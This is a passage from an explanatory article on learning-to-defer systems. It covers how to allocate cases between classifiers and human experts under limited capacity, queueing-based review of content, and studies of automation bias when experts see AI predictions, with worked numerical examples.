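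The argument that joint training makes a classifier brittle without experts rests mostly on this reasoning. In theory, Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate still gives the most probable class the highest score among the classes, even on deferred inputs, so a flexible enough model need not neglect them. Alves and colleagues also warn against joint training, but both deferral systems in their experiments used the same separately trained classifier, so they didn't test how a jointly trained one performs without experts. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* did compare the two kinds of classifier with nothing deferred. The jointly trained one recognised 64.3% of the positive images and the two-stage one 44.2%. But these models deferred nothing at their chosen deferral cost, so the jointly trained one had little reason to specialise.

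A jointly trained classifier specialises more when the team expects people to handle more of the cases. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) trains the model for a stated maximum share of cases that people can take. When that share is small, the model has to do well on most inputs, so a model trained for people to take half the cases is unsuitable on a day when they can take only a tenth.

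### Filling a limited number of places

A general classifier makes a shortage less harmful, but the team still has to choose which cases the expert sees. Alves and colleagues make this choice for a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's fraud alerts. One model estimates the classifier's chance of being right on each alert, and another estimates each analyst's. The team then enters how many alerts each analyst can take, and a constraint solver searches for the best way to assign the batch within those limits. Because the limits are used only in this last step, the team doesn't have to retrain the models when staffing changes.

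With a single pool of interchangeable experts, the calculation is simple. Let $q_i$ be the classifier's chance of being right on case $i$ and $p_i$ the expert's. If the expert takes the set of cases $S$, the expected number of correct answers is

$$\sum_i q_i+\sum_{i\in S}(p_i-q_i).$$

The first sum doesn't depend on which cases the expert takes, so the best choice is to rank the cases by the expert's advantage, $p_i-q_i$, and fill the expert's places from the top. When capacity falls, the cases with the smallest advantage lose their places first.

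Other ways of filling the places can waste much of the expert's time. Take the earlier variation in which 50 of the 200 unclear cases are so poor that the classifier gets 30 right and the expert 28. On the other 150 the classifier gets 110 right and the expert 142. If the expert has time for only 100 cases, the totals are:

| Who gets the 100 places | System right |
|---|---|
| Cases on which the classifier is least accurate | 925 |
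| First come, first served | 931 |
| Cases on which the expert's advantage is largest | 937 |

Sending the least certain cases first uses half of the expert's places on images that the expert can't read either, compared with a quarter if the rule simply runs first come, first served until the expert is full.

The solver's limit can be an exact number of cases or a maximum. With an exact number of 200, it would send the expert even the 50 cases on which the classifier is slightly better, whereas with a maximum of 200 it would leave those with the classifier.

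Alves and colleagues tested the method on alerts from a dataset of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. They added up the errors per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as a small fraction of that. In one typical setting, the total was 4.58 for the classifier alone, 4.0 for random assignment, 3.4 for the new method and 3.63 for a rival method that offers each alert to the most suitable analyst and moves to the next when that analyst is full. Across six settings, the average reduction in the total was 8.4%.

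The results provide little evidence about analyst shortages, because none of the nine simulated analysts was absent in any test. Each took about a tenth of the alerts, with individual limits varying by around 20%. Batch assignment also delays the first alert of the day until the last one arrives, which is acceptable for an account application but not for a card payment at a till.

### Putting a price on waiting

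On a social network, a harmful post does damage while it waits for review, and users lose access to a post that was wrongly removed. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), since retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, treats review as a queueing problem. The classifier immediately keeps or removes each post, and that decision stands until a reviewer reverses it, so delay does harm only when the classifier was wrong.

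Sending every post to reviewers fails when posts arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. Suppose one post arrives every minute and the reviewer takes two minutes on average to finish one. After 1,000 minutes, about 500 posts are waiting, and a new one will wait about 1,000 minutes, by which time people may have stopped reading it. Compared with a system that has no reviewers, a benchmark that reviews half of the posts promptly cuts the loss by half. Over a long enough run, sending everything cuts it by at most a third, even though the reviewer is just as busy.

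Their algorithm, BACID (Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay), sends a post of type $k$ to the queue only if

$$\beta\,r_k\,\ell_k\;\geq\;Q_k(t).$$

Here $r_k$ is the expected loss per period from leaving the classifier's decision in place, $\ell_k$ is the number of periods people will keep viewing the post, and $Q_k(t)$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant $\beta$ sets how long a queue the platform will tolerate. Whenever a reviewer is free, the algorithm picks the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly reviewers handle that type, and takes its oldest post.

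In one simulation, people view every post for 500 periods. Borderline posts have an expected loss of about 0.35 per period, and mostly harmless posts have one of about 0.08. With the default $\beta$ of about 0.032, the rule admits a borderline post to the review queue when five or fewer posts are waiting, and a mostly harmless post when at most one is. The queue never holds more than eight posts. When the number of reviewers drops from nine to two, the rule turns away mostly harmless posts first, and eight posts take about 80 periods to review, so reviews still arrive early enough to be useful.

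BACID's loss stayed close to that of a benchmark in which reviews happen without delay. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that knew the staffing and arrival rates in every period but ignored the actual queue.

Rules of this kind can leave some types of post without any reviews. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform where a text post has a 50% chance of being harmful and a video has a 95% chance. Videos also appear later and have a shorter life. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers never reach a video. Without any reviewed videos to learn from, the classifier leaves them all up. In a simulation with about 38,000 videos, reviewers saw none. The remedy is a separate priority queue, which holds at most one post at a time, for types that the system can't yet classify with confidence.

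*To Defer or Not to Defer?* puts an explicit price on each part of the decision for a language model with human reviewers. In its experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each round of waiting costs 0.03 per case. The reviewers finish a case in 35% of rounds. The paper gives the highest accuracy at which a review is still worthwhile, which for these prices is

$$1-\left(0.25+\frac{0.65}{0.35}\times0.03\right)\approx0.69.$$

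Even when no cases are waiting for review, the model's answer should be kept if it is more than 69% likely to be right. If reviews were instant, the threshold would be 75%. It falls as the queue grows, and when eight cases are waiting, the model answers everything itself. With these settings, the classifier in the worked example would keep the unclear cases, since it gets 70% of them right. Taking the queue into account made no difference when reviewers finished each case before the next arrived, but it helped a lot when they were slower.

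Both papers assume that reviewers are always right, so they don't account for experts making more mistakes when they hurry through a long queue. They also need good estimates of the classifier's accuracy to decide which cases lose their place in the queue. On medical exam questions, the language model's confidence was a poor estimate of its accuracy. When one model gave the same answer 20 times out of 20, it was right only 79% of the time.

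### What to do with a case nobody can take

Some cases will come up when no expert is free, however the system ranks them. The algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, for example, chooses only among the experts present, and if there are none, the classifier has to answer. A team can also let the case wait or refuse to decide it. In the worked example, suppose the expert misses one day and can then answer 250 cases a day at the usual 85% accuracy, which is optimistic if the expert tires.

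| Choice for the 200 unclear cases | Right | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with the general classifier | 140 | 60 wrong answers |
| Answer with the specialised classifier | 110 | 90 wrong answers |
| Wait for the expert | 170 | 30 wrong answers and a backlog that lasts four days |
| Refuse | None | 200 people without a decision |

Letting the model answer anyway suits decisions that are urgent or easy to reverse. The team can mark these answers as provisional and have the expert later check those with the largest expected advantage, much as BACID does with posts. This approach does not suit a specialised classifier without a fallback, or an irreversible decision such as surgery.

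Waiting preserves the expert's accuracy but delays other people's cases too. If the expert can answer 250 cases a day, 200 cases are waiting at the end of the missed day, and the backlog then shrinks by 50 a day. The total is 500 days of delay for 30 more correct answers, or about 17 days per answer. This may be worthwhile for a biopsy report that nobody will act on until next week, but not for a suspected stroke. If the expert can answer only 200 cases a day, the backlog never clears, and every later case waits a day unless the classifier takes some of them. A team that chooses to wait therefore needs spare expert capacity, and a daily limit set to prevent fatigue may not leave any.

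Refusing avoids wrong answers only when the person can go elsewhere, for example to another hospital. In fraud review, a refusal is a decision, because it turns the customer away. Alves and colleagues report results for a policy of rejecting every alert. When a missed fraud counted as much as about 88 wrongly rejected customers, this policy cost about the same as letting the classifier decide. When a missed fraud counted as much as 3.5 wrongly rejected customers, it cost 1.7 times as much as the classifier in one setting and 3.8 times in the other.

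## Choosing what the expert sees with a routed case

When the system routes a case to an expert, the screen can show the classifier's prediction, a message that the system has deferred, both, or neither. The system loss does not account for this choice, but in experiments it has changed people's accuracy by several percentage points.

### Four messages for the same photographs

Bondi and colleagues compared all four options with 198 people recruited online. Participants judged whether an animal was present in each of 80 camera-trap photographs, seeing 20 with each type of message. A deferral rule had sent all of these photographs to a human, but the researchers didn't tell the participants this.

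| Message with the photograph | People right |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues state the first two figures, and the other two follow from the averages they report. Participants did better when they were told about the deferral and worse when they were shown the prediction. The researchers suspect that participants took the deferral message as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder. They didn't measure how long people looked, so this is a guess.

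The harm from showing the prediction depends partly on how the photographs were chosen. The experiment used equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, but the model was right on 57.7% of all 1,297 test images that the rule deferred. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. These effects average to a loss of 1.8 points on the sample. If the model were right 57.7% of the time, the loss would be about 0.7 points, and at 63% it would disappear.

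Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it because participants disagreed with wrong predictions more often. When they saw no prediction, participants were right on about 66% of the images the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong. The question had only two answers, so they disagreed with 34% of the model's correct predictions and 51% of its wrong ones. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was correct and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong, which is about 15% and 17% of those disagreements. On balance, people gave way in roughly one disagreement in six, about as often when the model was wrong as when it was right. They gave way more often when they were unsure of their own answer.

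### Why giving way costs accuracy on routed cases

This kind of indiscriminate following is bound to lower accuracy on routed cases. Let $p$ be the expert's accuracy on them and $q$ the classifier's. Cases that both get right count towards both figures, so the share that only the expert gets right exceeds the share that only the classifier gets right by $p-q$. If the expert gives way in a fraction $g$ of disagreements, regardless of who is right, the expert's accuracy changes by

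$$-g\,(p-q).$$

The deferral rule routes cases where $p$ is predicted to be larger than $q$, so if the rule is working, the change is a loss. In the worked example, $p-q$ is 15 points on the 200 unclear cases.

| Share of disagreements in which the expert gives way | Expert right, of 200 | System right, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 946 |
| One in six | 165 | 941 |
| Half | 155 | 931 |
| All | 140 | 916 |

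If the expert's and the classifier's errors are independent, the expert is right and the classifier wrong on 51 of the unclear cases, while the classifier is right and the expert wrong on 21. Showing the prediction therefore helps only if the expert is more than 2.4 times as likely to switch to a correct prediction as to a wrong one.

### Automation bias in expert readers

Bondi and colleagues' participants were mostly amateurs, and professionals might be harder to mislead. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when the suggestion is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes: commission errors, in which a person adopts a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

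Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
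|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misjudged unaided. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the AI system was simulated. Its 30% error rate would be high for a product that reads every mammogram, but it equals the classifier's error rate on the unclear cases in the worked example. A classifier that defers its hardest cases will often be wrong on them.

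A smaller experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, did include unaided readings. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking showed that their gaze settled on the images slightly less. But on healthy breasts that the tool had wrongly marked, the share of readings that correctly cleared the woman rose from 21% to 39%. One reason may be that the scores shown with the marks reassured the readers. In one published example, the scores were only 10% and 35%. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study had only ten readers and 14 cancers that the tool missed, but the readers clearly treated an unmarked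 image as safer.

Rosbach and colleagues measured how often AI advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. Their 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger. The experts relied on the AI more when they had less time, so showing an unreliable prediction to an expert hurrying through a long queue is probably a bad idea.

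### Advice from language models

Advice written in fluent prose can mislead doctors too, even doctors trained to check it. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and the option of reading ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to check their output. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, and their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

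About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages therefore include physicians who never saw the planted errors, and the effect on those who did was probably larger. As in the mammogram study, the comparison is between good and bad advice, so part of the gap is the benefit of the good advice.

Advice can also discourage people from admitting they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect in experiments where participants could consult a language model or decline to answer. The effect appeared even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. For a routed case, "I can't tell" is often a useful answer because it can lead to a second opinion or another test.

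### When the system hides only some of its predictions

The evidence so far suggests that it is better to hide the model's prediction on routed cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether clinicians who don't see the prediction decide as they would without any AI. Their 259 participants, mostly hospital doctors, each treated nine patients described in an online survey. The patients had acute respiratory failure (severe shortness of breath), and each could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each condition has its own treatment, so every patient required three decisions.

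The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see some scores replaced by a message that the model "defers to you". Those 134 first had to confirm that this message meant neither yes nor no.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which of the model's 135 predictions for the study's 45 patients to hide. They hid 28, of which only about 10% were right. This separates how clinicians react to a hidden prediction from how well a system can find its own mistakes. No real deferral rule could choose so well. In the worked example, 70% of the predictions on routed cases are right.

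On those 28 conditions, the results were:

| | Before any AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decision | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level but left missed treatment as high as if the clinicians had seen them. The remaining difference in accuracy, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatment was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating this illness may do more harm than overtreating it.

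The other 107 predictions were mostly right, and both groups saw all of them. For these conditions, accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with some hidden. If all 135 decisions count equally, accuracy would be roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the bad ones hidden. Selective hiding was the most accurate overall, but it lowered accuracy for the patients whose conditions the model had passed to the clinician.

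Missed treatment rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, but by only two among the 78 who had. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points for physician assistants and nurse practitioners and by 10 for physicians. Hiding those predictions restored 13 points for the physician assistants and nurse practitioners and two for the physicians. Jabbour and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because the groups were too small for formal tests. The clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians, either of which might explain the difference in missed treatment.

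The study used written cases, so no patient's health depended on the answers. The cases without AI always came first, so practice, haste or boredom could also have contributed to the change from the baseline. The comparison between the two groups with AI doesn't have this second problem. There, hiding the wrong predictions raised accuracy by five points but didn't reduce missed treatment.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

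In both experiments, people did better when the system hid wrong predictions than when it showed them. The experiments conflict on whether it helps to tell people that the system has deferred. In the photograph experiment, people who saw this message did better than people who saw nothing from the system. In the patient experiment, clinicians who saw it missed more conditions than they had before any AI was involved.

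The most likely reason is that each photograph required one judgment and each patient required three. If the system defers on a photograph, the person has no other output to reason from. If it scores pneumonia at 90 and defers on heart failure, the clinician already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not look for another. Jabbour and colleagues similarly suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. They also think that some clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the check at the start. The Nottingham readers made a similar inference when they paid less attention to unmarked cancers.

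Two differences in method may also contribute. Bondi and colleagues report overall accuracy for each message without separating missed animals from false alarms, so the 61.9% could conceal a shift towards answering "no animal". Their participants also knew that an AI was involved and saw the images without a message mixed in with images that had one, whereas the clinicians' baseline was measured before anyone had mentioned AI. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other datasets or levels of expertise, although the two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew about the deferral.

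Giving clinicians the same patients with either all or only some of the scores hidden would test the main explanation. Until someone runs that experiment, a team whose cases each pose a single question can reasonably show the deferral and hide the prediction. If each case poses several questions, hiding every prediction would lose the benefit of the good ones. The team could instead ask the expert to answer the deferred questions before seeing the other scores, though neither study tried this.

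### Recording a judgement first, and other safeguards

Asking the expert for an answer before showing the prediction is itself a safeguard. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in code, summarises earlier research showing that people over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. It also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, except when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

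Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no advantage in accuracy from putting the clinician first. In the trial, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis before giving their own, while others answered first and could then revise. Both groups also received a summary of where the two analyses agreed and disagreed. The clinician-first group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards, and the AI-first group scored 85%. The difference between the two final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

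This result fits the formula above. The AI scored close to 90% on its own, so $p-q$ was negative and giving way to it helped. On routed cases the expert is supposed to be the better of the two, so a safeguard that slows down giving way is more useful. In the same trial, when the clinician answered first, the language model's own analysis repeated all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first, apparently because it anchored on the clinician's answer. A team that wants a separate opinion from a language model should have it answer before it receives the expert's answer.

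Answering before seeing the prediction took the clinicians about 9% longer per case, though this too could be chance. For a team with 200 routed cases a day, that is as much work as 18 extra cases. The team gets two answers per case, one before the prediction appears and one after. In the worked example, if the expert switches to the model's answer in one of every six disagreements, they change about 12 answers a day. About 8.5 of these changes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and 3.5 do the reverse. After five days, the team would have about 43 harmful changes and 18 helpful ones, which is enough to conclude that it should stop showing the prediction. During the test, the team can keep using the first answers as final, so the test doesn't reduce accuracy.

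Hiding the prediction takes less work, but it may change how people use the system's advice elsewhere. In a preregistered experiment, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people financial decisions with an AI that either always advised or abstained at random. The advice was equally good in both versions. People who rated themselves as experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own judgement. Among people who rated their expertise low, abstention tended to reduce acceptance. So a team that hides predictions on routed cases should also check how its experts respond to any advice they see on the rest.

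The evidence for training is weaker. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still followed planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it wasn't sufficient. Clinicians with experience of decision-support tools did better in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, but it's unclear whether the experience was the cause. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists three more safeguards that Dratsch suggested: showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammogram study didn't test any of them.

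The screen's design can also bias the expert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking suggested annotations were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If accepting the classifier's answer takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, the interface adds to the bias. Leaving the answer fields blank, or making every answer take equal effort, would avoid this.

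### Learning which information to give

All of these choices so far apply to a whole queue, but information that helps on some cases may be useless or harmful on others. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* lets the system choose, case by case, both who answers and what extra information that expert receives. The system makes both choices before it sees the extra information. Let $\varepsilon_{j,k}(x)$ be the probability that expert $j$ gets case $x$ wrong after receiving source $k$, with $k=0$ meaning no extra information. Let $\beta_j$ be the fee for consulting the expert and $\gamma_k$ the fee for the source. The best choice is the pair that minimises

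$$\varepsilon_{j,k}(x)+\beta_j+\gamma_k.$$

Suppose we count fetching a patient's earlier scans as equivalent to 0.03 errors. Fetching them is worthwhile if they raise the expert's accuracy from 85% to 90% on unclear cases, but not if they raise it from 95% to 96% on clear ones. The scans can also change who should answer. If the classifier is right 88% of the time and the expert 85%, the ordinary rule keeps the case with the classifier. But if the scans would raise the expert's accuracy to 92%, subtracting 0.03 leaves 89%, which is still above the classifier's 88%, so the case should go to the expert with the scans.

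Training such a system is harder than the formula suggests. One natural approach multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, but this can pick the wrong expert. Suppose expert A has a cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with an expensive source, and expert B has a cost of 0.20 either way. Consulting A without the source is best. But one version of the multiplied loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs. That gives 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, so the system consults B because the source raises A's score, even though the best choice doesn't use the source.

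The proposed method avoids this by estimating each error rate in relation to a result that the team always has, which is whether a chosen expert is right without extra information. In the scan example, the expert alone is wrong on 15% of unclear cases. Suppose that with the scans the expert errs on 4% of the cases they would have got right alone and on 44% of those they would have got wrong. The overall error rate is then

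$$0.85\times0.04+0.15\times0.44=0.10.$$

The 15% comes from every training case, and only the other two rates have to come from the cases where the team fetched the scans. In a simulation where the team fetched a source for a quarter of the cases, using every case for the first rate reduced the variance of the estimate by 47.5%.

The method had the lowest average cost at every fee on two tasks, checking factual claims and detecting fraud. The margins over a simpler method were small, for example 0.253 against 0.258 on fraud. All the experts were programs, which can answer the same case with and without a source and keep no memory of the first attempt. A person can't easily do that, so Rosbach and colleagues waited two weeks between the two sets of readings, and the Nottingham team waited six.

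If the expert records a judgement before seeing the classifier's prediction and another after, the training method gets both of the answers it needs in one sitting. The prediction could then be one of the sources, with a fee of zero, and the system would learn which cases it helps to show it on. The estimates would hold only for an expert who keeps answering first, because someone who sees the prediction from the start may lean on it more. They would also assume that the expert reacts to the prediction in the same way every time, but the researchers in the mammogram study gave readers ten correct suggestions at the start because they expected trust to depend on what people have seen before.

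## Deciding what to automate when a person has the last word

Learning to defer assumes that whoever the rule picks makes the final decision. In many workplaces, though, a person reviews every case and may reject the classifier's answer. The system loss doesn't describe this arrangement, because leaving a case with the classifier no longer guarantees that its answer stands. The system can only influence the reviewer's decision through what it puts on the screen.

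### When review improves on the classifier

On the 800 clear cases, the classifier gets 776 right and 24 wrong. Suppose the expert reviews all 800, corrects 10 of the 24 errors and overturns 25 of the 776 right answers. That leaves 776 + 10 − 25 = 761 right, 15 fewer than without the review. If the expert also answers the 200 unclear cases as before, the system gets 931 cases right a day instead of 946, only one more than the expert would get alone, and the expert again has to look at all 1,000.

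The reviewer in this example is fairly good at spotting errors. They changed 42% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones, so they were 13 times as likely to change a wrong answer. But the classifier gives 32 right answers for every wrong one, which leaves far more to spoil than to fix. Let $q$ be the classifier's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $s$ the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. Review changes the share of correct answers by $c(1-q)-sq$, so it helps only if

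$$\frac{c}{s}>\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The right-hand side is 32 when the classifier is 97% accurate and 2.3 when it is 70% accurate. The same reviewer would therefore raise the number of correct answers on the unclear cases from 140 to about 160. But the expert gets 170 of these cases right without the classifier, so sending them straight to the expert is still better.

The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If they aren't, this review is worthwhile when correcting an error matters more than 2.5 times as much as avoiding a mistaken override.

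A team can test its reviewers by scoring only their overrides, since cases where reviewer and classifier agree don't affect the comparison. If overrides were as likely to help as to hurt, a day's 35 overrides would include 10 or fewer improvements only about once in 120 days, so one such day is good evidence that this reviewer overrides too readily. The team needs the true answer for each override, which selective labels can hide.

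Review can also improve on the classifier. If the expert overrides it only because of information it lacks, they might correct six of its errors and overturn four of its right answers, for a total of 778 correct.

### What happens when people review a machine's answers

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are mostly evidence about human review. The effects below are differences between average scores, divided by the scores' standard deviation.

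| Performance of people with AI, compared with | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI did better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average an organisation would have done better to use whichever of the two was better alone. The review condition explains part of the split in the last two rows, since a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. The reviewers also matter, as one set of experiments shows. The AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, so the ratio that reviewers had to beat was 2.7 for both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's 73%. On the birds, they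 were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the algorithm overall are also better at judging when to trust it.

A gain measured across a whole task, as in the bird study, may not appear when people see only the cases a model defers. Bondi and colleagues used only deferred photographs and found that seeing the model's prediction lowered people's accuracy.

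The results varied widely between experiments, and the newest are from mid-2023. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, which is the closest design to deferral in the collection. Their average effect was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether the effect is positive or negative.

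The main evidence for keeping human discretion comes from a software fault at the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline. In August 2016, the county gave its call workers a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk to the children, and the workers decided which calls to send for investigation. If the tool rated the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or more, it flagged the call as a mandatory investigation, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. The county later found that database queries had returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were badly wrong.

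*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares workers' decisions with recalculated scores for 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. The workers used the tool, sending 71% of the calls that deserved a mandatory flag for investigation, up from 58% before it arrived. But they didn't follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake because of the fault.

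Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then accepted the family for services in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the rest. These acceptance rates are the strongest evidence because investigators decide at least partly independently of the tool, whereas the other comparisons treat the tool's corrected score as the standard.

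The study can't show whether the workers met the review condition. They declined 29% of the calls that deserved a mandatory flag, but because the labels are selective, we can't tell how many of those decisions were mistakes. Some of the decisions were probably sensible, since workers also had to consider things the score left out, such as a recent investigation of the same family. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers succeeded particularly because they could still look up the underlying records, which were correct, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

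This suggests treating review as insurance against faults. Suppose a similar fault cuts the classifier's accuracy on the clear cases from 97% to 80%, and the reviewer still corrects the same share of errors and overturns the same share of right answers. The reviewer then fixes about 67 errors and overturns about 21 right answers, a net gain of 46 that day, compared with a net loss of 15 on an ordinary day. Reviewing every clear case would therefore improve overall accuracy only if undetected faults affected at least about one day in four. Reviewing a random 5% of the clear cases would reveal the fault with much less work, because those 40 cases would contain about eight classifier errors instead of one.

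### Measuring how people respond to a score

A team that lets a person review some cases has many arrangements to choose from, and testing each one on people would take too long. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky instead measure a single curve, $V(\theta)$, which is the share of cases that people classify correctly after seeing the AI's score $\theta$. Each case is a statement, and $\theta$ is the AI's probability that it is true. The scores are calibrated, so 70% of the statements with a score of 0.7 are true.

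If the AI's answer stands without review, the chance that it is right is $\max(\theta,1-\theta)$. The best policy therefore gives the person a case only when

$$V(\theta)\geq\max(\theta,\,1-\theta).$$

This resembles the ideal deferral rule, but the left-hand side already includes how people react to the AI. A team therefore doesn't need a theory of whether people trust it too little or stop making an effort. The method does assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system words the message or which other cases it automates.

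The curve also shows whether to reveal the exact score. Suppose the system reported 0.5 whenever the score was 0.4 or 0.6. If $V$ curves upwards, $V(0.5)$ is lower than the average of $V(0.4)$ and $V(0.6)$, so the vaguer report reduces accuracy. If $V$ has another shape, the vaguer report could help, for example because people work harder when the AI seems unsure.

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw a score from OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned money for correct answers. The curve of their accuracy against the score bent upwards, which favours showing the score. They were less accurate than the AI alone whenever the score was under 0.33 or over 0.69.

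| AI's score | Right if a person decides after seeing it | Right if the AI's answer stands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

Participants could have matched the AI in the first and last rows by repeating its answer. They under-responded to it mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that weighing their own evidence correctly would have raised participants' accuracy by 1.7 points, while weighing the AI's score correctly would have raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier X-ray experiment erred differently, so a hospital shouldn't rely on this curve.

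Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements with a score of 1 than on those with a score of 0.5. The harm within one session was small. Showing the scores lowered the chance that a participant's own evidence pointed to the right answer by 2.7 percentage points for statements scored below 0.25, and by 0.1 points over all statements.

They then used the curve to design policies, registered them in advance and tested five on 2,000 new participants.

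| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's answer stands on confident cases; people see the score on the rest | 74.9% |
| AI's answer stands on confident cases; people see no score on the rest | 74.7% |
| AI's answer always stands | 73.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three scores (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) | 72.5% |
| People decide every case and see the exact score | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see no score | 68.9% |

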